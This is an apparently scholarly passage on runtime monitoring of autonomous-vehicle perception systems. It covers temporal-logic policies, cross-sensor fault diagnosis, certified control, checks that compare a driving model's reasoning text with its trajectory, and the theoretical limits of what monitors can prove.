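The formula determines the buffer's size. The formula's history is the number of earlier frames needed to evaluate it, and its horizon is the number of later frames. The position-based class policy has a history of one and a horizon of zero, so the monitor needs two frames, including the current one. The part of the cyclist policy that the monitor checks at each frame has a horizon of five, so the monitor needs six frames. A policy requiring an object to "eventually" receive a class, with no deadline, has no finite horizon, so PerceMon can't evaluate it.

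A formula about future frames delays the verdict. Suppose the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence of 0.75 in frame 10. The monitor can't confirm that the policy holds for this frame until frame 15, which is half a second later at ten frames per second.

If the cyclist's confidence drops to 0.55 in frame 12, the policy is violated whatever happens in frames 13 to 15, but a monitor that waits for the full horizon before evaluating frame 10 reports the violation only at frame 15. The engineer can avoid this wait by rewriting the policy to look backwards: if an object's confidence is now below 0.6, it must not have been a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7 in any of the last five frames. This version forbids the same traces but has a horizon of zero, so the monitor raises the alarm in frame 12.

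Rewriting doesn't help with every policy. If the detector must classify a new object within one second, no monitor can establish a failure before that second is over.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon with YOLO and a tracker in the driving simulator CARLA, using two situations in which perception networks often fail. In one, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They added one to ten other vehicles to see how the computing time grew, and it stayed below a millisecond per frame on average. They don't report how many violations the monitor found or how many of the detector's errors it missed, so the experiment shows that the tool is fast enough but doesn't show how useful its alarms are.

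### Consistent detection

The monitor checked two policies in these scenes. The first concerns objects that the detector reports with high confidence. If such an object is well inside the image, it must also have been in the previous frame with sufficient confidence:

$$\forall id_1@f.\Big(P(id_1)>0.8\wedge \text{inside}(id_1)\rightarrow \ominus\,\exists id_2.\,(id_1=id_2\wedge P(id_2)>0.7)\Big)$$

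The condition "inside" is short for four comparisons, which check that each edge of the box is far enough from the corresponding edge of the image. It prevents alarms about objects that have just come into view from the side. The formula doesn't start with $\Box$ because PerceMon evaluates it at each frame.

Suppose the image is 800 pixels wide and the engineer sets the margin at 20 pixels. All the boxes below are far enough from the top and bottom of the image:

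| Track | Left and right edges of the box | Confidence in frame 41 | Confidence in frame 42 | Result at frame 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 300 and 340 | 0.74 | 0.86 | satisfied |
| 18 | 420 and 455 | 0.66 | 0.91 | violated |
| 19 | 510 and 560 | not in the list | 0.88 | violated |
| 20 | 4 and 60 | not in the list | 0.93 | satisfied, too close to the edge |
| 21 | 600 and 650 | 0.95 | not in the list | satisfied |

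Track 18 violates the policy because the detector's confidence rose too quickly, but the pedestrian may just have walked under a street lamp. Track 19 could be someone who stepped out from behind a van, in which case the detection is correct and the alarm is false.

Track 21 is the most worrying case, because the detector was 95% confident of an object and then lost it. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote the policy because detectors often miss an object after detecting it with high confidence. However, the policy's quantifier covers only objects in the current frame, so the monitor does not report the loss when it happens. If track 21 returns in frame 43 with a confidence above 0.8, the monitor reports a violation then, but if the object never returns, the monitor never reports the loss.

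An engineer can correct this by choosing the objects from the previous frame instead:

$$\ominus\,\forall id_1.\Big(P(id_1)>0.8\wedge \text{inside}(id_1)\rightarrow \bigcirc\,\exists id_2.\,(id_1=id_2\wedge P(id_2)>0.7)\Big)$$

The formula requires each confident object in the previous frame to appear in the current one. It needs no future frames, and track 21 violates it in frame 42. It still allows no gaps, whereas the VDTA for the pedestrian crossing allowed two missed frames.

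### Overlapping boxes

The second policy is meant to detect boxes that jump across the image. Each object's box must share at least 30% of its area with the same object's box in the previous frame. If the boxes overlap less, the tracker may confuse two objects.

If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high and moves 30 pixels sideways between two frames, the old and new boxes share a strip 10 pixels wide and 100 high. The overlap is $1{,}000/4{,}000 = 25\%$, which violates the policy. A shift of 28 pixels would leave exactly 30% and satisfy it.

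How far a box may move between frames depends on its width. A nearby car 200 pixels wide may move 140 pixels, while a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide may move only 7. If a bump shakes the autonomous vehicle's camera, the pedestrian is likely to cause an alarm first.

The result also depends on which box is larger, because the formula divides by the area of the current box alone. If a box grows from 40 by 100 pixels to 100 by 200 around the same centre, the old box covers only 20% of the new one, which violates the policy. If the box shrinks from the larger size to the smaller, the overlap is 100%. Dividing by the total area the two boxes cover would give 20% in both cases.

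### An error in the published formula

The formula that Balakrishnan and colleagues give for this policy in their preprint does not express it correctly. With "overlap" standing for the 30% condition, it reads:

$$\forall id_1@f_1.\,\ominus\,\exists id_2@f_2.\,(id_1=id_2\rightarrow \text{overlap})$$

The error comes from combining "there exists" with an implication, which is true whenever its left side is false. Suppose track 17 has jumped 30 pixels and the previous frame also contained track 23. The formula requires only one object $id_2$ that makes the implication true. Track 23 does so because its identity differs from 17, as would any other object with a different identity, so the formula holds regardless of the overlap. The version Balakrishnan and colleagues published in the conference proceedings contains the same error, although their formula for consistent detection correctly combines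 "there exists" with "and".

The correct formula uses "for all":

$$\forall id_1@f_1.\,\ominus\,\forall id_2@f_2.\,(id_1=id_2\rightarrow \text{overlap})$$

The two formulas give different results for track 17 depending on what else was in the previous frame:

| Objects in the previous frame | Published formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| track 17 only, with 25% overlap | violated | violated |
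| track 17 with 25% overlap, and track 23 | satisfied | violated |
| track 23 only | satisfied | satisfied |
| none | violated | satisfied |

The published formula can thus detect a jump only if the object was alone in the previous frame. It is also violated when an object appears after an empty frame, even though there is no earlier box to compare. Combining "there exists" with "and" would be a poor correction, because every new object would then violate the policy, including those entering at the edge of the image.

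The experiments could not have revealed the error, since they measured only computing time. A test with one pedestrian wouldn't have revealed it either, because both formulas then give the same result. The shortest test that exposes the missed jump has two frames and two objects. Engineers can write such short traces by hand, decide the correct verdict for each beforehand and run the monitor on them. They need at least one trace that violates the policy, because a formula that is always satisfied passes every other test.

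The same pattern appears in an illustrative template by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PerceMon, but their actual requirement for overlapping boxes correctly uses "for all" with an implication. Their logic allows another mistake that is as easy to overlook. If a quantifier includes "@" and a time variable, the monitor uses the object's box from the frame in which it selected the object. Without them, it uses the box from the frame it is currently evaluating. If the engineer leaves them out of the overlap policy, the monitor compares each box with itself, so the overlap is always 100% and the policy can never be violated.

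A formula can also express exactly what the engineer intended and still be impractical. Hekmatnejad and colleagues first required that no object's confidence fall by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the frame rate dropped below ten per second. They judged this too strict and revised it to compare later confidences only with the object's first one. If a car has confidences of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.64 in three successive frames, the drop from 0.9 to 0.64 violates the original policy. The revised policy allows it because 0.64 is within a tenth of 0.7, the first confidence. The revision reduces alarms but misses the drop from the second frame to the third.

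### Spatio-temporal perception logic on recorded drives

Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, combines TQTL with operations on regions, as STQL does, and adds operators that follow a region through time. One operator computes the part of the image that an object's box covers in every frame of an interval, and another computes everything the box covers in at least one frame. Users can therefore write a single expression to require that an object's boxes in the current frame and the next three all share some area, without separate comparisons between frames. STPL can also describe three-dimensional boxes, and users can add their own functions, for example to check whether a box contains any lidar points.

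Hekmatnejad and colleagues tested their policies on six consecutive images from KITTI, a public collection of recorded drives. SqueezeDet produced the labels and boxes, and the researchers assigned the identities by hand. The policy that an object must keep its class was violated within a tenth of a second. Object 2 was a cyclist in the first two frames, a pedestrian in the third and a cyclist again in the fourth, while its box stayed in almost the same place.

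In the fifth frame, object 2 became a pedestrian again, but for a different reason. Its box shrank from 212 by 269 pixels to 107 by 230 and nearly matched object 3's previous box. The identity had passed to a different box, and the researchers note that the data contain such tracking errors. The overlap policy would not have detected this error, because the new box lay entirely inside the old one, so the two policies complement each other.

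If single changes of class are too common to justify an alarm, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the correct class in at least four frames out of five. *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, a poster about a related research project, lists similar decisions to make before writing a policy, such as how many frames the system may misclassify an object for, how long it should track a hidden object, and whether it must detect every vehicle within lidar range, every vehicle visible to the camera, or both. The logic can express any of these choices but can't determine which is right.

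In the largest test, Hekmatnejad and colleagues used a policy to check labels made by people. Under this policy, if a confidently detected object disappears while away from the edges of the image, another object must be hiding it. They checked the "largely occluded" (mostly hidden) labels in KITTI's 21 tracking sequences and found inconsistencies in 17. In one sequence of 390 images, the monitor took less than two seconds to find three frames in which a car had this label without good reason. Engineers use such labels to train and test detectors, so a policy can be useful before a car goes on the road.

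In nuScenes, another public dataset, the researchers found a frame whose labels omitted a car that was visible in the camera image but had returned no lidar reflections. The labels for the next frame included the car, which violated a policy that any car approaching from ahead must already have been present in the previous frame. A related policy detects boxes that contain no lidar points because another car blocks the lidar's view. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that such a box may be desirable, since a good tracker should remember a car that is briefly hidden.

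These checks were all done offline. The STPL monitor starts at the last frame of a recording and works backwards, so it can't run during a drive in this form. Some formulas also take a lot of computing time to evaluate, although the researchers identify a restricted part of the logic that keeps this time manageable. Most of their policies also assume that the tracker gives each object a unique and lasting identity. When it doesn't, they suggest matching objects by overlapping boxes, as in the position-based policy for Tempe, which makes the formulas longer.

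### Newer policy languages

In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications*, Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues (2026) present a logic for motorway driving in which a formula can name a particular vehicle and refer to where it was earlier. This suits manoeuvres such as overtaking, where the relative positions of two specific cars change over time. They evaluated the logic by checking models of driving scenarios, not detector outputs.

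Kapoor and Kapoor (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, write formulas about embeddings rather than named objects. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, so that similar images have similar numbers. Kapoor and Kapoor avoid labels because, they argue, translating sensor data into labels requires additional learned components, which are often unreliable and may not match what the engineer means. With embeddings, a policy can require that the embedding of the current view never come too close to those of example images showing something dangerous. This could cover hazards for which a detector has no class. However, people can't read an embedding as they can read "pedestrian, 0.91", and the policy depends on which images the network gives similar embeddings. In tests on robots that handle objects,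 the method's verdicts agreed closely with the ground truth. Kapoor and Kapoor did not test it on cars in traffic.

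## What can the outputs be compared with besides themselves?

A radar may detect a pedestrian that the camera's network has missed. The policies described so far can't use that evidence, because they compare the network's outputs only with one another. A monitor that also receives the radar's list of detected objects can find the disagreement. The comparison helps as long as the two sources don't make the same mistake at the same time.

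### Diagnostic graphs

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a general method for such comparisons. It treats a perception system as a set of modules, such as a camera detector and a lidar detector, each of which produces an output. Each module and each output has a list of failure modes, the specific ways it can go wrong. The camera detector's output, for instance, can omit an obstacle or misclassify one. The monitor treats the modules as black boxes and runs pass-or-fail tests on their outputs, mostly by comparing two of them.

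A diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes that could make it fail. The monitor uses the test results to find the failure modes that best explain them. Antonante and colleagues call this fault identification and distinguish it from fault detection, which only establishes that something is wrong. Identification matters to engineers and accident investigators, who need to know which module failed. It can also affect the vehicle's response, since missing a pedestrian ahead is worse than misplacing a car on the far side of a divided motorway.

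Suppose that a camera, a lidar and a radar each produce a list of objects, and the monitor compares the number of objects in each pair of lists. It counts only objects in the area that both sensors cover. The car approaches a pedestrian, whom the lidar reports and the camera does not:

| Position of the pedestrian | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
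| outside the radar's view | fail | pass | pass | a camera fault or a lidar fault |
| inside the radar's view, and the radar reports them | fail | fail | pass | a camera fault |

While the pedestrian is outside the radar's view, one test fails, and the monitor can't determine whether the camera has missed someone or the lidar has reported someone who isn't there. The two radar tests pass only because they don't cover the pedestrian's position, so they support neither explanation.

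Once the radar reports the pedestrian too, the camera disagrees with both other sensors. The monitor selects the explanation with the fewest faults, which is now a single camera fault. This explanation can be wrong, because the test results would be identical if the lidar and the radar had both reported the same non-existent object.

### The limit on identifying faults

A graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the test results always identify the faults correctly when at most $\kappa$ are present at once. Suppose each test compares two possible faults. It passes if neither is present, fails if exactly one is, and can do either if both are, since two detectors may make the same mistake. With $N$ possible faults, the graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if it meets these conditions:

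- $\kappa \le (N-1)/2$.
- Every fault belongs to at least $\kappa$ tests.
- For every whole number $q$ from 0 to $\kappa-1$, any group of $N-2\kappa+q$ faults shares tests with more than $q$ faults outside the group.

When three sensors all cover the pedestrian, $\kappa=1$, so the monitor can identify one fault but not two. Identifying two requires at least five possible faults with enough tests between them. When only the camera and the lidar cover the pedestrian, $N=2$ and $\kappa=0$, so the single disagreement in the example remains ambiguous.

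These conditions come from research, begun in the 1960s, on computers whose processors test one another. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), illustrates the limit with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. Five processors would be enough to identify two faults, but each has only one tester, so the ring can identify only one fault. Suppose processor 5 rejects processor 1, processor 2 rejects processor 3, and the other tests pass. The faulty processors may be 1 and 3, or they may be 1 and 2, because a faulty processor can reject a sound one. More tests among the same five processors would remove the ambiguity.

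The limit also depends on when a test can pass despite faults. For the graph that Antonante and colleagues built for Apollo, $\kappa$ is 5 if every test fails whenever any of its faults is present. It drops to 3 if a test may pass when all of its faults are present, and to 0 if a test may pass whatever faults are present. Tests of the last kind are the easiest to build, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will identify even a single fault.

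### Apollo in a simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on version 7 of Apollo in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. They monitored the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the fusion module that combines their results. For each output they considered three failure modes: a missed object or a detection of one that doesn't exist, a position error of more than 2.5 metres, and a wrong class. Checking all six pairs of outputs for each failure mode gave 18 tests.

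The test for missing objects compares only the lengths of the two lists. If the camera misses a pedestrian on the left and reports a non-existent one on the right, the lengths match and the test passes. The position test may still fail, because the monitor pairs the two objects and finds them far apart, but the monitor then reports the wrong kind of fault.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned lorry and two turkeys walking into the road. The simulator supplied the true positions and classes, so the researchers could count the monitor's mistakes. Their most accurate method for identifying faults was probabilistic. It learns how likely each test is to detect a fault and how likely it is to fail without one, then looks for the most probable set of faults. It was right about 96.7% of the outputs' failure modes and 83.0% of the modules', or 93.3%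 overall. (The paper's text calls 96.7% the overall figure, but its table gives that number for outputs alone.)

These percentages include every correct finding that a fault was absent. The method found only about 67% of the faults that occurred, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real.

A much simpler rule, raising an alarm whenever any test failed, was better at detecting that something was wrong. It was right in 89.1% of cases, compared with 76.7% for the probabilistic method, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. The simple rule may therefore be better when the monitor is used only to decide whether the vehicle should slow down.

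The probabilistic method also has a weakness in its formula. Let $d_i$ be the probability that a test detects fault $i$, and $a_i$ the probability that it fails on account of $i$ when $i$ is absent. The probability that the test passes is

$$P(\text{pass})=\prod_{i\ \text{present}}(1-d_i)\prod_{i\ \text{absent}}(1-a_i).$$

With $d_i=0.9$ and $a_i=0.02$ for both the camera and the lidar, a test comparing them passes with probability $0.1\times0.98=9.8\%$ if only the camera has missed a pedestrian. If both have missed the pedestrian, the formula gives $0.1\times0.1=1\%$, but the two lists would actually agree and the test would pass. The formula treats two faults as two separate chances of detection, so it is least accurate when both detectors make the same mistake.

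In one scenario, the radar detected a deer that the camera missed, and the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's view and entered the lidar's. The camera and the lidar both missed it, so no test failed and the alarm stopped for a few metres, until the radar detected the deer again.

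In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, the first alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision on average, and there were no false alarms. The runs show that there was time to stop, but the monitor did not control the brakes, so they did not test whether the car would stop. They also show that detectors using different sensors can make the same errors. Apollo's camera and lidar detectors both use neural networks, and both could miss an animal that is rare in their training data.

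### A certificate built from lidar points

Lidar measurements can serve as evidence without a second detector to interpret them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the car's main software must justify each action to a small checker before the car carries it out. The main software submits a certificate containing the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them. If the checker rejects the certificate, it blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one.

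This division of work makes the checker simple. Jackson and colleagues considered giving the monitor its own perception software, but concluded that such a monitor would be either too complex to verify or too crude to use. In snow, for example, a lidar receives reflections from nearby flakes. A monitor that brakes whenever a tenth of the points are close could miss a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view, and could still brake for snow on an empty road. Telling snow from obstacles requires a filter, which makes the monitor harder to verify. Under certified control, the main software does the filtering and the checker examines only the result.

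To continue ahead, the main software must show that the lane is clear for at least the car's stopping distance. Each lidar point is evidence of an unobstructed line from the sensor to the place where the light was reflected. The certificate lists the points in rows across a rectangle that represents the lane, and the checker verifies the following:

- Every point is at least the stopping distance away.
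- The points reach the edges of the rectangle, to within the permitted gaps.
- Neighbouring points and rows are no further apart than the permitted gaps.

Suppose the permitted gaps are 10 cm horizontally and 20 cm vertically, and a pedestrian is standing in the lane within the stopping distance, blocking some of the beams. The certificate fails whether the main software includes the points reflected from the pedestrian, which are too close, or omits them, which leaves too large a gap. Sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among the points but can't invent any. The checker will therefore reject the certificate even if the camera network missed the pedestrian completely.

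Jackson and colleagues used Z3, an automated reasoning tool, to check that certificates of up to 100 points rule out any obstacle larger than the gaps. They also proved by hand that the checker's code follows its specification. The checker has 32 lines of code, while the software that filters the snow and builds the certificate has 2,162, most of them in general-purpose libraries. They drove with a slightly earlier version of the code than the one they proved correct, though they describe the two as functionally equivalent.

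The road tests used a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, with confetti for snow. The checker accepted certificates when the road beyond the confetti was clear. The researchers then altered the filter so that it wrongly removed thin obstacles (plastic cables representing fallen branches). The missing points left gaps, and the checker rejected the certificates. They used a fixed stopping distance, based on the car's top speed, because the car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough.

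The proof covers only obstacles that are both wider and taller than the gaps between lidar points. A tall, thin pole can go undetected between two columns of points, and a slanting pole can also be missed. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, so it may stop the car for either. Its guarantee covers only the lane at one moment, so a pedestrian about to step off the kerb is outside the rectangle and does not affect the certificate. The guarantee also depends on the lidar's distances being correct. A faulty filter in the main software may fail to produce a valid certificate for a clear road, which can cause unnecessary braking.

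### Predicting failure from the conditions

Some detectors work well in daylight but fail in rain at dusk. A monitor can warn that the car is leaving the network's operating domain, the conditions in which the network works safely, without checking any particular output. Engineers usually know what the system must do, but not the conditions under which the network will do it. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) therefore learns the monitor from simulations. Its example is a network that reads speed signs, whose performance may depend on the car's speed or the weather. A test on labelled images would not reveal this.

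Their main example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre of the runway. A controller uses the estimate to steer the aircraft. One possible requirement is that the aircraft is never more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than ten time steps. The researchers simulate taxiing between 6 am and 6 pm, with rain in a third of the runs and the aircraft starting up to 8 metres from the centreline.

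VerifAI, their software toolkit, turns the simulations into training data. It keeps only information that the aircraft could reliably observe in operation, such as the weather and the time of day. Torfah and colleagues suggest leaving out the camera images and TaxiNet's estimates, so that the monitor doesn't depend on the component it supervises. The toolkit divides each run into short windows and labels each window by whether a violation follows within a set number of steps, which should leave enough time to switch to a human pilot or another safe controller. A learning algorithm then produces a monitor that predicts the label from the conditions in the window.

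Two windows with identical conditions can have different labels. Suppose 100 windows all have light rain at 5 pm, and a violation follows 20 of them because of runway reflections that no sensor measures. A monitor that receives only the weather and the time has to treat all 100 alike. If it always warns, 80 warnings are unnecessary, and if it never warns, it misses 20 violations. Torfah and colleagues resolve such contradictions before training, but this can only determine which of the two errors the monitor makes, so measuring the reflections would help more.

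The method also assumes that the network fails in the simulator under the same conditions as in reality, and that the simulations include the conditions that matter. The published taxiing scenario varies clouds and rain but not snow, so a monitor trained on it would have no basis for warning about snow. In a car, such a monitor could warn against relying on the camera in heavy rain, but it would give no warning if the detector missed a pedestrian on a clear afternoon.

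### Comparing a model's reasoning with its trajectory

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and outputs a trajectory directly. Because these models don't output a list of objects, a monitor can't check policies about bounding boxes. Some of them also write a short explanation of each decision, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) treats this text as a specification and checks whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre it describes.

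One study examined Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA that writes an explanation and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The study collected 150 pairs of texts and trajectories in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. An unreliable text makes a poor specification for the trajectory, so annotators first judged whether each text was true to the scene, safe to follow and logically coherent. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of those made claims that the images did not support, such as describing a car in the next lane as the vehicle ahead. Of the 75 texts about keeping to a lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

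Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 did not match their trajectories. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of finding these cases automatically. The simplest converts both the text and the trajectory into labels from a fixed list and checks whether they match. The others pass the text and the trajectory's coordinates to a second AI model, the judge, which scores their agreement from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm.

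Coordinates alone can mislead the judge on a bend. In one case the text described a nudge to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. The road itself curved right, and relative to the centre of the lane the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left. The researchers' "lane-aware" monitor uses a detailed map to give the judge these positions within the lane. With Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model, as the judge, the results were:

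| Monitor | Mismatches found (of 26) | Alarms on matching pairs (of 74) | Unsafe trajectories found (of 9) | Alarms on safe trajectories (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels, no judge | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Judge with coordinates | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Judge with coordinates and lane positions | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |

A mismatch was a useful warning sign. Annotators rated 27% of the mismatched trajectories unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. But most mismatches were harmless, so only 7 of the lane-aware monitor's 25 alarms were for unsafe trajectories. A simple monitor ignored the text and raised an alarm when another road user was within about two seconds' reach. It found 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and raised 33 alarms on safe ones.

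Nine unsafe trajectories is a small sample, so Yu and colleagues collected another 15 from hazardous scenes. Ten of these did not match their texts. The lane-aware monitor raised alarms on 7 to 10 of the 15, depending on the judge, and the version without lane positions did about as well. It was also harder to decide what counts as a mismatch in these scenes, where two annotators agreed on 14 of 18 cases.

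The model makes a new plan about ten times a second, so the monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for two mismatches in a row. In a test with a smaller judge, Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches found from 88% to 60%. The judge also lacks information about other vehicles, so it sometimes treated slight acceleration as a failure to "keep distance" even when the gap to the car ahead was safe.

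For a system without an object list, the text at least gives the monitor a stated manoeuvre to check. It also names objects that a separate detector could look for, which might reveal some of the unsupported claims. Yu and colleagues had people screen the texts in their experiments and left automatic screening to future work. However, a text mentions only what the model selected as relevant, and the same model produces the trajectory. If the model fails to detect a pedestrian and the text says the vehicle will keep to its lane, a trajectory straight through the crossing matches the text.

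## What does a pass or a violation prove?

A monitor that compares a driving model's text with its trajectory can work correctly even when the model has missed a pedestrian. Monitors that check labels and boxes can also be correct while the network is wrong.

### What a correct monitor guarantees

The basic requirement for a monitor is soundness. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, define it for a monitor that can accept or reject a trace $f$. If $\varphi$ is the set of traces that satisfy the policy, the monitor is sound when

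$$\text{accept}(f)\Rightarrow f\in\varphi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{reject}(f)\Rightarrow f\notin\varphi.$$

The monitor must also base each verdict on a finite part of the trace and never change it afterwards. This definition of soundness involves only the trace and the policy, so a sound monitor can accept a list of objects unrelated to what is actually on the road.

A monitor that returns "not yet decided" at every frame is sound for every policy, because soundness doesn't require a verdict. A complete monitor accepts every trace that satisfies the policy and rejects every trace that violates it. Aceto and colleagues show that if a trace may end at any point, no useful policy has a monitor that is both sound and complete. Before the first frame arrives, the trace is empty, and the empty trace either satisfies the policy or violates it. A complete monitor must therefore give its verdict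 before seeing any frames, and since verdicts never change, every drive gets the same one. Real monitors meet a weaker requirement, such as rejecting every violation without ever confirming that a drive was safe.

Tools can generate a sound monitor automatically. *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025) describes monitors that are correct by construction, because researchers have proved that translating the formula into a program preserves its meaning. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the formula itself, such as the one in the published overlap policy. Schirmer's tool SpecVerifier looks for such mistakes and found critical bugs in existing specifications for aircraft monitors.

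### Which policies can reach a verdict

A safety policy is one whose every violation shows up within a finite number of frames. For a co-safety policy, the same is true of every satisfaction. The following examples use the classification by Bollig:

| Policy | Can a finite trace prove a violation? | Can a finite trace prove satisfaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector delivers a list in every frame | yes | no |
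| The detector eventually reports the traffic light | no | yes |
| The detector reports the traffic light within 50 frames | yes | yes |
| The detector keeps delivering lists, with gaps of any length | no | no |

Bollig calls a policy monitorable if every partial trace has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. The policy that allows gaps of any length is not monitorable, because after any number of frames the lists may continue or stop for good.

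The requirement that every new object eventually receive a class has the same problem. An object that has gone 100 frames without a class may get one in the next frame, and once every object has a class, another may appear that never gets one. Schirmer describes two provisional verdicts for such cases, "presumably false" while any object lacks a class and "presumably true" when none does. A deadline of one second is often more useful, because an object that still has no class after that is a definite violation.

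For some policies that are not monitorable, a monitor can still reach a verdict on certain traces. Suppose the detector must either deliver a list in the second frame or deliver lists infinitely often. If the second frame has a list, the monitor can accept at once. If it doesn't, no later frame can settle whether the detector satisfies the policy. Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Partial Monitoring*, argue that monitors for such policies are worth building because they can still check the policies in part.

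For a safety policy, a pass means only that the monitor has raised no alarm, because the verdict stays "not yet decided" for as long as the policy holds.

### From the outputs to the road

Engineers want to draw a conclusion about the road, which takes an argument with two premises:

1. The outputs satisfy the policy.
2. The outputs describe the road accurately enough.
3. Therefore, the situation on the road satisfies the policy.

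A policy might forbid the car from entering a crossing while a pedestrian is on it. The monitor checks whether the detector's list contains a pedestrian within the crossing. If the detector misses a pedestrian who is there and the car enters, the monitor records a pass, even though the car has violated the policy as its writer meant it.

The argument is valid, but the monitor shows only that the outputs satisfy the policy. The accuracy premise needs separate evidence, and how much accuracy is enough depends on the policy. For the crossing policy, a box that is a few pixels too wide is acceptable, but a missing box is not.

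Formal specifications can leave the assumption of accurate perception unstated. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) cites requirements for an unmanned aircraft that contain the condition "horizontal Intruder Distance > 250", which treats the perception system's estimate as the actual distance. The paper also discusses a language whose term for "is a pedestrian" refers to the ground truth, which no monitor can evaluate during a drive. Timed quality temporal logic refers explicitly to the detector's classes and confidences, so a monitor can evaluate it, but its verdicts then describe only the detector's list of objects.

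Writing policies about the whole vehicle instead of the detector doesn't remove the premise. Schirmer arranges monitoring policies for autonomous aircraft in five levels. Three come from existing aviation standards, and he added the levels for missions and operations. His examples have rough equivalents for a car:

| Level | Schirmer's example | Comparable policy for a car |
|---|---|---|
| item | The lidar delivers a valid measurement at least once a second | The detector delivers a list in every frame |
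| system | Acceleration readings match the change in velocity | The camera and lidar report the same number of objects |
| aircraft | The altimeter shows a climb within one second of the command | The speed falls within half a second of a braking command |
| mission | The aircraft reaches waypoint A, then B, then G | The car reaches its stops in the planned order |
| operation | The aircraft begins a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace | The car pulls over within 30 seconds when an ambulance approaches |

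Like the amber-light rule, the ambulance policy counts as satisfied if the detector misses the event that should trigger it, even though it is worded as a statement about the road. Results for the braking policy are better supported, because wheel sensors measure the speed and engineers know how accurate those sensors are. The hierarchy helps identify which signals each policy depends on, and therefore what the accuracy premise has to cover, but it gives no reason to believe the premise.

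### Two roads, one trace

No improvement to the policy can make up for information that is missing from the trace. To prove this, let $s$ be everything that happens on and around the road during a drive, and let $T(s)$ be the trace that the monitor receives. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) defines a monitor as a function $M$ from finite traces to verdicts. The verdict for the drive is then $M(T(s))$, and for any two drives

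$$T(s_1)=T(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;M(T(s_1))=M(T(s_2)).$$

Suppose a car drives along an empty road, and the detector correctly outputs an empty list of objects in every frame. Now suppose the same drive has a pedestrian ahead whom the detector never reports. If the other signals, such as speed and map position, are also the same, the two drives produce identical traces, so a monitor that passes the first must also pass the second.

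The proof doesn't depend on how the monitor works. A richer logic, a longer buffer or a second neural network that reads the same trace would change $M$, but the two verdicts would still be equal. A monitor that chose randomly would raise an alarm with equal probability on both roads. A monitor can catch the missed pedestrian only if it also raises an alarm on the empty road. Bensalem and colleagues mention the extreme case of a monitor that warns on every input, which makes the monitored network safe but useless.

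A radar that detects the pedestrian would make the traces differ. The proof would then apply to the trace that includes the radar's output, and to pedestrians whom both sensors miss.

Bollig calls two runs indistinguishable if an observer receives the same observations from both. He uses four small systems to show when an observer can infer a hidden error. The driving examples here are added for illustration:

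| What the observer receives | Driving example | When the observer can infer the error |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual observation at the moment of the error | The detector crashes and sends no list | at once |
| A telltale observation after a fixed delay | The detector's computer overheats and sends an error code two frames later | after the delay |
| A telltale observation after a delay of any length | The detector labels a waiting pedestrian as a post until the pedestrian walks off | eventually, with no limit on the wait |
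| Nothing unusual | The detector never reports the pedestrian | never |

When a car is approaching, a detection that can take unlimited time is little better than none. Bollig's method for deciding which case applies also needs a model of everything the system can do, and nobody has one for a perception network on a public road.

### Errors that look like correct outputs

A persistent miss is the simplest error of this kind. If a detector cannot recognise a person in an unusual posture, a minute of empty detection lists gives the monitor no more evidence of the error than one empty list. The monitor could have applied a policy about gaps in detection if the detector had reported the person even once.

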